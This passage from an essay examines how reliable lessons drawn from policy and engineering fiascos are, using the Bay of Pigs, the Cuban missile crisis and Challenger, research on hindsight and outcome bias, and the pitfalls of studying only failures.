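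| Kirkpatrick | The CIA planned badly and did not tell the president that the odds had fallen | Have uninvolved experts appraise the odds repeatedly |
| Bissell | Officials in Washington weakened the plan to keep it deniable | Commit enough force or call it off |
| Warner | Planners misunderstood why an earlier operation had worked | Check that the conditions of a past success still hold |

A careful reformer could adopt several of these at once, but not all, because people involved in the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about whether the CIA needed more political control or less. A month after the invasion, Schlesinger sent Kennedy a memorandum, now in the National Security Archive's collection, that praised the British for keeping their secret service under "continuous policy control". He later proposed putting the CIA under the State Department. Bissell's office thought officials outside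 the agency had already been deciding operational matters they did not understand. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, had written much the same in May 1961.

Newer evidence can be partisan too. Jack Pfeiffer, a CIA historian, spent years on a multivolume history of the Bay of Pigs operation. One volume, on the Eisenhower years, was about as hard on the agency's leaders as Kirkpatrick had been. Another rejected Kirkpatrick's findings, and the CIA left it unfinished because its reviewers thought the scholarship was poor and the tone polemical. A reviewer quoted by the History News Network called Pfeiffer's work "an apologia" for the officers closest to the operation.

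### The missile crisis

The missile crisis, which Janis used as his example of a careful group, has changed as much as the Bay of Pigs. McCauley had already counted its first, hasty decision as groupthink. The counts in Esser's review make even the careful choice of the blockade look more like the Bay of Pigs. Both decisions met five of the eight conditions on McCauley's list, while Pearl Harbor met only three. The conditions alone would therefore not have distinguished Janis's model failure from his model success.

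The later evidence concerns what the group did not know. In 1992 a Soviet general revealed that Soviet forces in Cuba had held short-range nuclear weapons, which an American invasion would have faced on the beaches. According to Soviet submariners, a captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962, while American ships were dropping small charges to force his submarine to surface. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, is said to have talked him out of it, although historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) attributes much of the peaceful outcome to luck. Dean Acheson, who had joined the early discussions, had already credited "plain dumb luck" in 1969, but he was defending the air strike he had favoured and Kennedy had rejected.

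Defenders of Janis can answer that care and luck worked together. The blockade gave decision-makers more time and kept American troops off beaches where they might have met nuclear weapons that nobody in the room knew about. A process that favours reversible steps is valuable precisely when decision-makers lack such facts. This is a good argument for choosing the blockade over an invasion, but the blockade also brought the American ships and the submarine together, so the careful decision created one of the moments when luck mattered most.

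Participants also concealed part of how the crisis ended. Kennedy had his brother Robert privately assure the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. A handful of advisers knew, and they hid the promise from the rest of the committee and from the public for years. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to conceal it. Janis therefore based his model of open deliberation on accounts that left out the concession. A reader who gives the concession most of the credit for ending the crisis might conclude that a leader needs a small circle and room to bargain privately, which is nearly the opposite of Janis's advice.

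Historians are still interested in Janis despite this. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Qureshi, 2026) calls his theory probably the most relevant one for diplomatic history.

### Challenger

The main facts about the *Challenger* disaster have hardly changed since 1986, but the number of explanations has grown. The groupthink explanation is based mostly on one document, the report of the Presidential Commission, from which Esser and Lindoerfer took their 88 statements.

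Two other studies used the same report as their main source, and their different findings show how much the result depends on who reads it. In 1991 Gregory Moorhead and two colleagues found all eight of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. In 1995 Esser found five, and did not find the illusion of invulnerability, the belief in the group's own morality or the stereotyped views of opponents. Esser found every decision-making defect on his list, but Moorhead's team did not find that the group had failed to consider the risks. Both studies concluded that groupthink was involved. If they are right, the reform is to change how the meeting is run, with a neutral leader and protection for doubters.

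The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. After reading NASA's engineering records and the transcripts of investigators' interviews, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the booster joints, and a manager at Marshall then waived it before each flight. Vaughan found that waiving a constraint, which looked reckless to outsiders, was a routine procedure with its own paperwork.

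Diane Vaughan called the process behind the Challenger disaster the normalization of deviance. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a ring came back eroded in 1981, engineers studied it and decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle kept flying. Later damage looked less alarming because they had already accepted something like it, and when worse damage appeared, they found engineering arguments for accepting that too. By January 1986 they were treating damage as normal that would have shocked them five years earlier.

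If Vaughan is right, inviting dissent would have done little for most of those years, because the engineers agreed that the joint was acceptable. Stricter enforcement would also have done little, because people were already obeying the rules. On her account, the programme needed somebody outside it to compare the current standard with the original one, and limits that it could not relax on its own.

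The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, a case she had not used to build her explanation, gave it some support. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes largely as a maintenance matter. But normalization of deviance is easy to see after an accident, because any organisation that runs complicated machines accepts many small deviations, and most never hurt anyone.

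Other writers blame the schedule. NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, and it managed nine in 1985. When Thiokol's engineers asked to wait for warmer weather, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, replied, "when do you want me to launch, next April?", which suggests he was under pressure to fly. He also complained that the eve of a launch was a terrible time to invent a new launch criterion, and Vaughan took that as the objection of someone who cared about procedure. She did not deny the pressure, but she thought it had become so much a part of the work that nobody had to weigh it consciously.

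Moorhead's team wanted Janis's theory to give time pressure a larger role, although time pressure did not predict groupthink in the cases studied by McCauley or by Tetlock and Peterson. If the schedule caused the decision to launch, the reform is a slower schedule, or a rule that whoever approves a launch must not also be responsible for delays.

Another explanation for the Challenger launch decision concerns the charts that the engineers showed the night before. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. He said they needed one chart plotting temperature against damage for every flight, because the pattern was visible only when the warm flights with no damage were included. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have all the data Tufte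 wanted plotted, and that he had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. The remedy is a standard of analysis for every safety argument if Tufte is right, and much earlier data collection if Boisjoly is right.

These explanations can all be partly true. A tight schedule, for instance, gives engineers a good reason to keep accepting a little more damage. But a reformer with limited money and attention has to choose which problem to address, and the remedies differ a great deal. Retraining the people who chair meetings would not change the flight schedule, and engineers could still gradually accept more damage under a slower one.

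### Doubts that never reached the top

Defenders of fiasco lessons can reasonably reply that although historians may never agree on causes, some findings appear in every account, and a designer can rely on those. The most promising candidate is that doubts never reached the decision-maker. This fits both Janis's account and Kirkpatrick's, and it is the usual lesson drawn from *Challenger*.

No serious account of the *Challenger* case disputes that the officials who gave final approval were unaware of the engineers' objection. The accounts differ only about why. The groupthink explanation is that managers shielded their superiors from bad news, while Vaughan thought the rules let managers settle the matter at their own level. In either case, it would help to have a rule that lets engineers take a safety objection straight to the final approver. Such a rule would help less if the main problem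 was that the engineers' chart made a weak case, although the launch director said the temperature information alone would have stopped him.

The finding is only half true of the Bay of Pigs, because Kennedy had heard a good deal of the case against the invasion before he went ahead. In February 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, forwarded a paper by Thomas Mann, a State Department official who had doubts about the plan. Gleijeses's notes list three memoranda that Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy in March and April. Fulbright argued his case both in a memorandum and in the meeting. Schlesinger may still be right that "the case against the operation was never fully stated", a complaint he made afterwards that Truthdig's *JFK Wanted To Dismantle the CIA. Why Didn't He?* reports.

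The doubts he missed came mostly from inside the government's own chain of command:

- Rusk never stated his doubts openly in the planning sessions, and his deputy, Chester Bowles, put his opposition in a memorandum to Rusk that did not reach the president.
- The Joint Chiefs wrote to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that no alternative was as likely to work as the original landing site. McNamara and Rusk both came away believing that the chiefs preferred the new one.
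- In January 1961 Hawkins recommended abandoning the operation if policy did not allow enough air support. He and the project's chief, Jacob Esterline, set out the decisions they needed in a memorandum that, by Bissell's own account, hardly went further than his office.
- On the night before the landing, Hawkins and Esterline told Bissell that cancelling the second air strike would mean disaster. Rusk offered to let Bissell and the CIA's deputy director telephone the president. They declined, and Rusk took this to mean that the strike was not vital.

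The most striking example came to light only in 2005, when a scholar noticed Pfeiffer's volume on the Eisenhower years in the National Archives. In November 1960, while preparing Bissell to brief the president-elect, his staff had concluded that a landing by 1,500 to 3,000 men was "unachievable" unless the Pentagon took part. The History News Network article reports no evidence that Bissell told Kennedy. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive told the Miami Herald that the CIA had written this judgement down and gone ahead anyway. The staff's conclusion is better documented than most evidence about the case because it comes from notes made at the time rather than from memory. But the lack of a record that Bissell told Kennedy doesn't prove that he didn't, since he could have done so in a private conversation.

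The new evidence therefore supports a narrower lesson than the popular one. The people who knew most about the Bay of Pigs operation's chances could not get their doubts past Bissell, its chief advocate. At NASA, too, the warning stopped with managers who had argued against it. Both cases support a rule that lets technical staff bypass a project's advocate to raise concerns, whichever historian is right about the causes.

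During the missile crisis, Kennedy also lacked vital information about the nuclear weapons in Cuba and on the submarine, yet the outcome was good. The comparison is not exact, because no American subordinate was withholding that information. But the case shows that leaders can lack vital information in successes as well as failures.

Agreement among the accounts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because accounts that repeat the same witness don't corroborate one another. Nearly everyone who writes about the night before the *Challenger* launch relies on the same testimony to the Presidential Commission, and much of what historians know about the CIA's side of the Bay of Pigs comes from Bissell, Dulles and a few colleagues. The claim that Hawkins and Esterline warned Bissell about the air strike, for example, comes from Kirkpatrick's survey, and he conducted his interviews after everyone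 knew that the landing had failed.

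## Hindsight in the accounts of failures

Kirkpatrick, his witnesses and every historian who has since written about the Bay of Pigs knew how it ended. This knowledge can distort an account even when the writer is honest and has all the documents. Psychologists have studied two such distortions. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it occurred. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision by its result, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Both matter because a lesson from a fiasco usually starts from the claim that somebody should have seen the failure coming.

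### How a known outcome changes the story

*I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes the usual explanation of hindsight bias. People who learn of an event want to know why it happened, so they look for things that led up to it. They mostly notice facts that fit the outcome, and they treat these as more important than facts that pointed the other way. Then they join the facts into a causal story, which makes the event look likely because it leaves out the facts that once made it look unlikely. They don't notice themselves doing this, and they believe they are describing the situation as it was.

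Suppose that engineers on a large project write 50 memos in a year, each warning of a different fault, and that one of these faults destroys the project. Before the accident, all 50 memos looked about equally serious to the manager. Afterwards, an investigator sees one memo that seems prophetic and 49 that seem irrelevant. If the report quotes only the one, readers will conclude that the manager ignored a clear warning, but nobody can tell whether that is true without seeing the other 49.

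Knowing the outcome can also change how historians read a single document. The Joint Chiefs gave an early version of the Cuban plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", and added that its logistics were marginal. Because Castro survived, the caution looks like the important part, but if he had fallen, historians would probably cite the memo as an endorsement with some routine military caution attached.

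### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. The passages were about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a 1967 near-riot in Atlanta, and two people in psychotherapy. Each student estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a last sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one. For three of these groups, the sentence was false.

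These are the average probabilities, in per cent, that one set of students gave for the war in Nepal:

| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real one) | 34 | 57 |
| Gurkha victory | 21 | 38 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 | 48 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 | 27 |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and groups. In every one, learning that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students seldom concluded that nothing else could have happened, since only about 2 per cent of those who read an outcome gave it a probability of 100 per cent.

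The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one set of students, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those who had read no outcome gave it 4.28. The same effect can make a memo read like a prophecy once the outcome is known. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who made the same observation about Pearl Harbor, one of Janis's cases. After the event, she wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear", but before it the signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

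Fischhoff accepted the obvious objection that people ought to change their minds when they learn how something turned out. Someone who knew of four nearly identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas had won, would be right to raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing that they had won a fifth. On a simple count, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60 per cent, about as much as the average shift in his experiment.

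His other two experiments largely answer the objection. In the second, 80 students read an outcome and then answered as they would have without knowing it. On average, they still put its probability 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had replied. This question has a right answer, and knowing the outcome does not help anyone find it. Guessers who did not know the outcome came within 3.5 points of the real replies on average. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who did not. An investigator who asks what officials could have foreseen is in much the same position as the guessers who knew the outcome.

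Being told that an outcome had happened raised the odds people gave it most when it had seemed least likely beforehand. This is a problem for the study of fiascos, which are often surprises. Fischhoff knew that his results were relevant to Janis's work, and he ended the paper by referring readers to, among other work, a review of Janis's *Victims of Groupthink* that he had written with his colleague Ruth Beyth.

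### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean d of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the gap between two group averages, measured in units of the spread among individuals (the standard deviation). If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than do about 65 per cent of people who don't know it, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

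An older estimate is nearly the same size, though it looks much smaller because it is on a different scale. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and reported a correlation (r) of 0.17, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35 for two groups of equal size. The two reviews differ more in how they describe the effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called it small and thought the bias might be less worrying than researchers commonly assumed. They estimated that it might change nobody's decisions in some conditions, and those of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people in others, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. At the top of that range, one or two members of a five-person inquiry might reach a different verdict.

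The average may also be too high for case studies of disasters, which are real events with bad outcomes. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. But a participant in an experiment spends half an hour on a short text about strangers, whereas an investigator may spend a year on a famous accident, and these averages don't show whether the extra time increases or reduces the bias.

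### Whether the experiment replicates

An online atlas of replications lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. The largest succeeded and the other two failed. In the successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know, with 890 participants and found an effect size of d = 0.60. They also repeated an experiment on judgements about the future from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), with 608 participants, and found d = 0.40.

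Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a d of 0.12. The reported interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The whole reported interval is above zero, though, so the result looks more like a weak bias than none. The other failed replication is Pinto (2024). Both projects looked for a link with depressive symptoms, and their summaries report the result in almost the same words, so they may describe the same data and count as a single failure.

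The sample sizes explain part of the difference. If both teams divided people evenly among the five conditions of the original, Chen's team had about 178 in each and Seda's about 86. A single comparison would then detect a true effect of 0.39 about 95 per cent of the time with the larger groups and about 72 per cent with the smaller ones. Seda's team could easily have missed an average-sized effect in any one comparison, but would have been very unlikely to miss one of 0.60, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the disagreement between the two results. The population might matter. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, mention a comparison across four continents that found the bias in every group except the Germans and the Dutch, possibly because they knew the material better.

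The original groups had about 13 to 20 people each. With a true effect of 0.39, groups of that size would produce significant results in roughly one comparison in five, but Fischhoff got them in 22 out of 24 in his first experiment. Either the effect among his students was far larger than the later average, or he was unusually lucky in his first results.

Fischhoff has since reviewed the field in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). He reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that those in other disciplines have implicated it in problems from medical diagnosis and patent disputes to safety engineering. He has an obvious stake in that verdict, and he summarises studies that he especially likes. But one or two failed replications of a single design are weak grounds for dismissing such broad evidence. The bias is probably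 real and modest, and it varies a good deal from task to task.

### Judging a decision by its result

Someone who overestimates how likely a disaster looked will naturally blame the people who risked it. Outcome bias separately adds to the blame, because it occurs even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a heart condition has forced a man of 55 to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this same decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had all the probabilities, so his death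 was not evidence of how well the physician had thought.

Across the matched pairs of cases, the students rated the version with the good result 0.70 higher on average. They gave both versions the same rating in 46 per cent of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44 per cent and the failure higher in 9 per cent. Each student saw both versions, and many repeated an earlier answer they remembered, which probably made the effect look smaller.

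Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people and showed different outcomes to different people. They found effect sizes (d) between 0.77 and 1.1, roughly two to three times the average for hindsight bias. A typical person who read about a success rated the decision higher than about 80 per cent of those who read about a failure. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated decisions higher when they succeeded (d = 0.64), though that estimate is imprecise (0.21 to 1.08).

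Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Their example is space shuttle accidents. Someone who knows only that a shuttle has blown up can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. The outcome becomes weaker evidence as the judge learns more about what the decision-maker knew. By the time the Presidential Commission had questioned the engineers and managers about the night before the launch, it knew most of what they had known, so the explosion was no longer much evidence of how well they had reasoned.

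### From the writer to the reader

Designers of AI rules seldom study a fiasco at first hand. They read about it, as Tetlock and Peterson did for their ten cases, so it matters whether hindsight bias gets into the text. Wikipedia keeps every past version of each article, so researchers can check for the bias by comparing versions from before and after an event. Von der Beck describes one such comparison, in which most articles showed no hindsight bias, but later versions of articles on disasters contained and arranged information in a way that suggested the disaster had been foreseeable.

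Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, then followed a state election. They questioned people before and after the result, and had others rate how strongly the Wikipedia article's versions from those times suggested a particular outcome. The individuals showed hindsight bias, but the article did not. Accounts of the past can therefore avoid it, and Wikipedia's seem to do so quite well for elections. This is harder with disasters, probably because readers and writers badly want an explanation. Von der Beck notes that an author can follow Wikipedia's rules on neutral tone and reliable sources while using only sources that support one explanation.

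In her own experiments, more biased authors wrote more distorted texts, and reading a distorted article could increase the reader's bias. Two of her other studies found that a plausible guess about what happened distorted people's judgement about as much as definite knowledge did, so the first week of press speculation may already shape an inquiry. Working as a committee is not much protection, since earlier studies she cites found that groups show at least as much hindsight bias as individuals.

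Inquiries also start under pressure to reach particular findings. Jervis (2022) observes in *Why postmortems fail* that after most high-profile disasters, before any investigation has started, people call for the missed warning signs to be identified.

The writer's own role matters too. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews evidence that people who had control over a setback tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. Memoirs by officials may therefore understate how foreseeable a failure was, and books by their critics may overstate it. Schlesinger is an exception, since he was present and blamed himself. Roese and Vohs also report that better stories produce more hindsight bias, because a clear beginning, middle and end makes the ending feel inevitable. This is a concern for the most cited cases, which are usually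 good stories.

### How much an inquiry can still get right

Hindsight bias does not make every inquiry wrong. It mainly distorts judgements of how likely an event looked beforehand, and it has less effect on findings about who received which document. The officials who gave final approval for the *Challenger* launch did not know of the engineers' objection, and that would still be true if the shuttle had landed safely. Phrases such as "clear warning" and "should have known" are much more vulnerable to the bias because they express judgements of probability.

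A modest hindsight bias often does not change the verdict on a decision. If an investigator without hindsight would have put the chance of losing a crew at 34 per cent, and hindsight raises that to 45 per cent, the launch was indefensible on either figure. The bias matters most when the true risk was close to what people normally accept. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. If the same held for rare events, a reasonable gamble with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would look like one with a 1 in 50 chance. That is an extrapolation, as none of his outcomes had seemed less likely than about 6 per cent beforehand. People also keep some memory of their doubts. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, found that participants' judgements in hindsight were considerably accurate, and that participants were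 well aware their earlier judgements had been uncertain.

A defender of fiasco lessons can add that reformers may legitimately use knowledge of the outcome because they are planning for the future. Roese and Vohs likewise regard using what an accident revealed to guide present and future plans as ordinary learning, and say the error lies in using it to judge people who could not have known it. So NASA can forbid launches in the cold without deciding whether anyone was foolish in 1986. But many lessons that people carry from fiascos to other fields are about conduct, such as that managers ignored warnings or that advisers were complacent. Hindsight can easily make reasonable people look complacent, and a case in which nobody was complacent gives little support to a rule against complacency.

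### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but he thinks that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, report smaller effects than other studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, but Guilbault's team, using a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and the size of the bias.

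The best-known technique for reducing hindsight bias is to consider the opposite, by explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less of the bias, although it didn't disappear. Roese and Vohs call the technique consistently effective. Wu and colleagues are more sceptical. Across 18 questions in five studies, they found that it significantly reduced the bias on ten and increased it on two. The increases may have come from asking people for too many alternatives. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way the invasion could have succeeded may take the difficulty as proof that it was bound to fail, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three.

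Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer (2021), in *Debiasing media articles*, had 164 people write an article about a dam from newspaper reports. Some knew that the dam had collapsed, and some of these received instructions for avoiding hindsight bias. Ten coders who did not know who had received what then rated how strongly each article suggested the disaster. The instructions worked when writers received them before writing, but had no effect when writers used them to revise a finished draft. An inquiry that waits until its final report is written to bring in a sceptical reader may therefore be acting too late, though this is one study of one short writing task.

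The way a question is put may also affect hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (a 2022 report), participants first judged with hindsight and were then told to judge from foresight. Their probability estimates fell, so they could still judge with less bias despite knowing the outcome. Two weeks later, participants' judgements followed whichever answer they had given last. If that holds outside the laboratory, an investigator should record the foresight judgement last, or at least separately from the hindsight one.

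Records from before the event address the problem more directly, because they replace a reconstruction with what someone wrote without knowing the outcome. The direct evidence is thin. Wu and colleagues cite one small study in which people who saw a written record of their earlier thoughts showed less bias. Their own experiments support the idea indirectly. Some participants, the performers, judged whether there was a person in heavily blurred photographs. Others, the evaluators, estimated what share of performers had seen a person. For photographs of equal difficulty, evaluators who had first seen the sharp version put that share about 35 percentage points higher when there was a person than when there wasn't. The gap was 8 points among evaluators who had not seen it. The bias shrank when the researchers showed evaluators where the performers had looked.

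By this standard, the Thiokol engineers' 53°F limit and the "unachievable" verdict of Bissell's staff are strong evidence, because both predate the events and so cannot reflect hindsight. Schlesinger's memoir is weaker evidence because he wrote it after he knew the result.

Old documents do not entirely remove hindsight bias, because the person choosing which ones to quote already knows the outcome. The safeguard is to read a warning alongside everything else the same people received at the time. Vaughan did something close to this with NASA's engineering records.

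## What goes wrong when only failures are studied

An investigator can describe a failure fairly by reading each warning alongside everything else that officials received at the time. Failures also need to be compared with similar decisions that turned out well, but most writers on decision fiascos study a handful of failures without making that comparison. Their general lessons can therefore be wrong even when each account is accurate.

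Social scientists call it selecting on the outcome when a researcher chooses cases because they failed (or succeeded) and then looks for features they share. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, points out that this supplies only half of the necessary information. A researcher can find out what two fast-growing countries have in common by studying them, but must also study slow-growing countries to learn whether the shared feature is unusual.

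### The missing number

Suppose 5 per cent of major decisions end as fiascos, and 80 per cent of the groups behind those fiascos showed symptoms of groupthink. An official notices the same symptoms in a group about to make a major decision. How worried the official should be also depends on the share of sound decisions that came from groups with symptoms. The table works through 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are fiascos and 950 are sound.

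| | If 60% of sound decisions show symptoms | If 10% of sound decisions show symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Fiascos with symptoms | 40 | 40 |
| Sound decisions with symptoms | 570 | 95 |
| All decisions with symptoms | 610 | 135 |
| Chance of a fiasco, given symptoms | 6.6% | about 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 8 |

The fiascos are identical in both columns. Researchers who studied all 50 without error would find symptoms in 40, but could not tell the official whether to treat the symptoms as a serious alarm or nearly ignore them. Studying another 500 fiascos would not help, because the missing number is how often the symptoms appear in groups that decided well.

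The likelihood ratio in the last row is how many times more common the symptoms are in groups heading for a fiasco than in sound groups. If 80 per cent of the groups heading for a fiasco show symptoms, the ratio is 8 when 10 per cent of sound groups show them too, and about 1.3 when 60 per cent do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fiasco after seeing the symptoms are the odds before multiplied by this ratio. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so a ratio of 8 raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 per cent. If 80 per cent of sound groups also showed symptoms, the ratio would be 1 and the symptoms would be useless as a warning.

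If a rule required a company to send every group with symptoms to an outside reviewer, the company would pay for about 15 reviews per fiasco in the first column and between three and four in the second. If Robert Baron is right that the symptoms turn up in most everyday groups, the real share of sound decisions made by groups with symptoms is probably closer to 60 per cent than to 10.

Published lists of cases can't show how common groupthink is. Esser's 1998 review has ten decisions that count as groupthink and five that count as vigilant, but this doesn't mean that two thirds of major decisions suffer from groupthink, because the 15 cases weren't a random sample. Janis picked his first cases because they had failed, and later researchers mostly studied his cases or others already suspected of groupthink. The proportion therefore reflects what interested the researchers. A list of forgotten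 cabinet decisions would probably give a very different proportion, which could be higher or lower.

According to the textbook chapter *Case Selection*, perhaps the most common strategy is to choose cases where both the suspected cause and the outcome occurred, then look within each case for evidence that one led to the other. This is a sensible way to trace how groupthink might cause a fiasco, but it can't show how often groupthink leads to one, because it excludes every group that had the symptoms and did fine.

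### Two claims on wider samples

Geddes tested some influential claims about countries on wider samples to show that the problem had misled scholars. One claim was that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow. Several scholars had argued this because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control over workers.

She scored each developing country's labour repression from 1 (free unions, legal and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (illegal or wholly controlled unions, practically no strikes, or very severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia, the more repressive countries grew faster, with an r² of 0.56, so differences in repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the differences in growth. Across all developing countries, the relationship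 was slightly negative, with an r² of 0.07. Among those at least as advanced as South Korea, the r² was 0.01. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers about as often as fast-growing ones.

The East Asian result also shows how a researcher can select on the outcome by accident. Countries in East Asia grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so a specialist in the region was studying unusual successes without choosing them for that reason. Similarly, a writer who takes cases only from the reports of official inquiries will end up with mostly failures, because governments rarely hold inquiries into things that went well.

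Geddes said that such a simple test could not disprove the claim about labour, since other factors might be hiding a real effect. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, doubt that case selection explains her contrast. They think that she left some relevant countries out of her narrower test and arguably misclassified others, such as Chile and Argentina. They also think that the correlations for East Asia and for the more advanced countries may be closer than they look. These are fair points about the economics, but scholars who looked only at five fast-growing countries still had no good evidence for the original argument, whether or not it was true.

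Collier and Mahoney also object that keeping only the extreme outcomes normally makes a real relationship look weaker within the sample, whereas Geddes found a stronger one. In their made-up example, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause across all cases, but by only 0.18 among the cases with high outcome scores.

The same can happen with fiascos if they come from a mixture of careless process and bad luck. A careless group then needs only a little bad luck to fail badly, while a careful group needs a lot. A researcher who compares fiascos only with each other will find careful groups that failed about as badly as careless ones, and may conclude that care makes little difference. So studying only failures can hide the danger of a bad habit, as well as make a harmless habit look dangerous when it is just as common in successes. Collier and Mahoney add that studying each case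 more closely does not fix this, since the cases are still the same unusual ones.

### Revolutions and the empty cell

Geddes also tested the claim in Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* that foreign pressure, especially defeat in war or the threat of invasion, had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Skocpol's main cases were France, Russia and China, all of which had revolutions. She used countries without revolutions to test other parts of her theory, but not this one.

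Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries whose landowners and villages fitted Skocpol's other conditions for revolution. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution in that time. Only Bolivia's defeat in 1935 was, with a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes concluded that a broader range of cases would have led Skocpol to a different view.

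Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) points out that Geddes's data give some support to Skocpol. Skocpol's claim might be only that foreign threat makes revolution more likely, and testing that requires comparing how often revolutions occur with and without foreign threat. Sekhon borrows an example from John Stuart Mill. Westerly winds blow in England about twice as much of the year as easterly ones, so rain would have to come with a west wind more than twice as often as with an east wind to suggest a connection.

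Geddes's table gave no number for the periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution, only the words "all others". Sekhon first counted them in the four countries that appeared nowhere else in the table, which had 684 such years between them, or about 34 periods of 20 years. By this count, a revolution followed 1 defeat in 8 but occurred in only about 1 in 18 of the periods without a defeat. When he included such years from all nine countries, the second figure fell to about 1 in 34. The periods Geddes left uncounted correspond to the sound decisions in the groupthink example, and counting them reversed the apparent conclusion.

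The support is weak, however, because it depends entirely on Bolivia. If that revolution had come four years later, it would have fallen outside the 20-year window and the rate after a defeat would have been 0 in 8. If the three revolutions had been spread at random among the roughly 44 periods in the smaller count, at least one would still have followed a defeat about 46 per cent of the time. Sekhon says it is not obvious how to test the difference for significance. He also warns that a weak state may be more likely both to be attacked and to have a revolution, in which case the defeat need not have caused the revolution. He agrees with Geddes about the research design, because Skocpol had not provided the data for the comparison.

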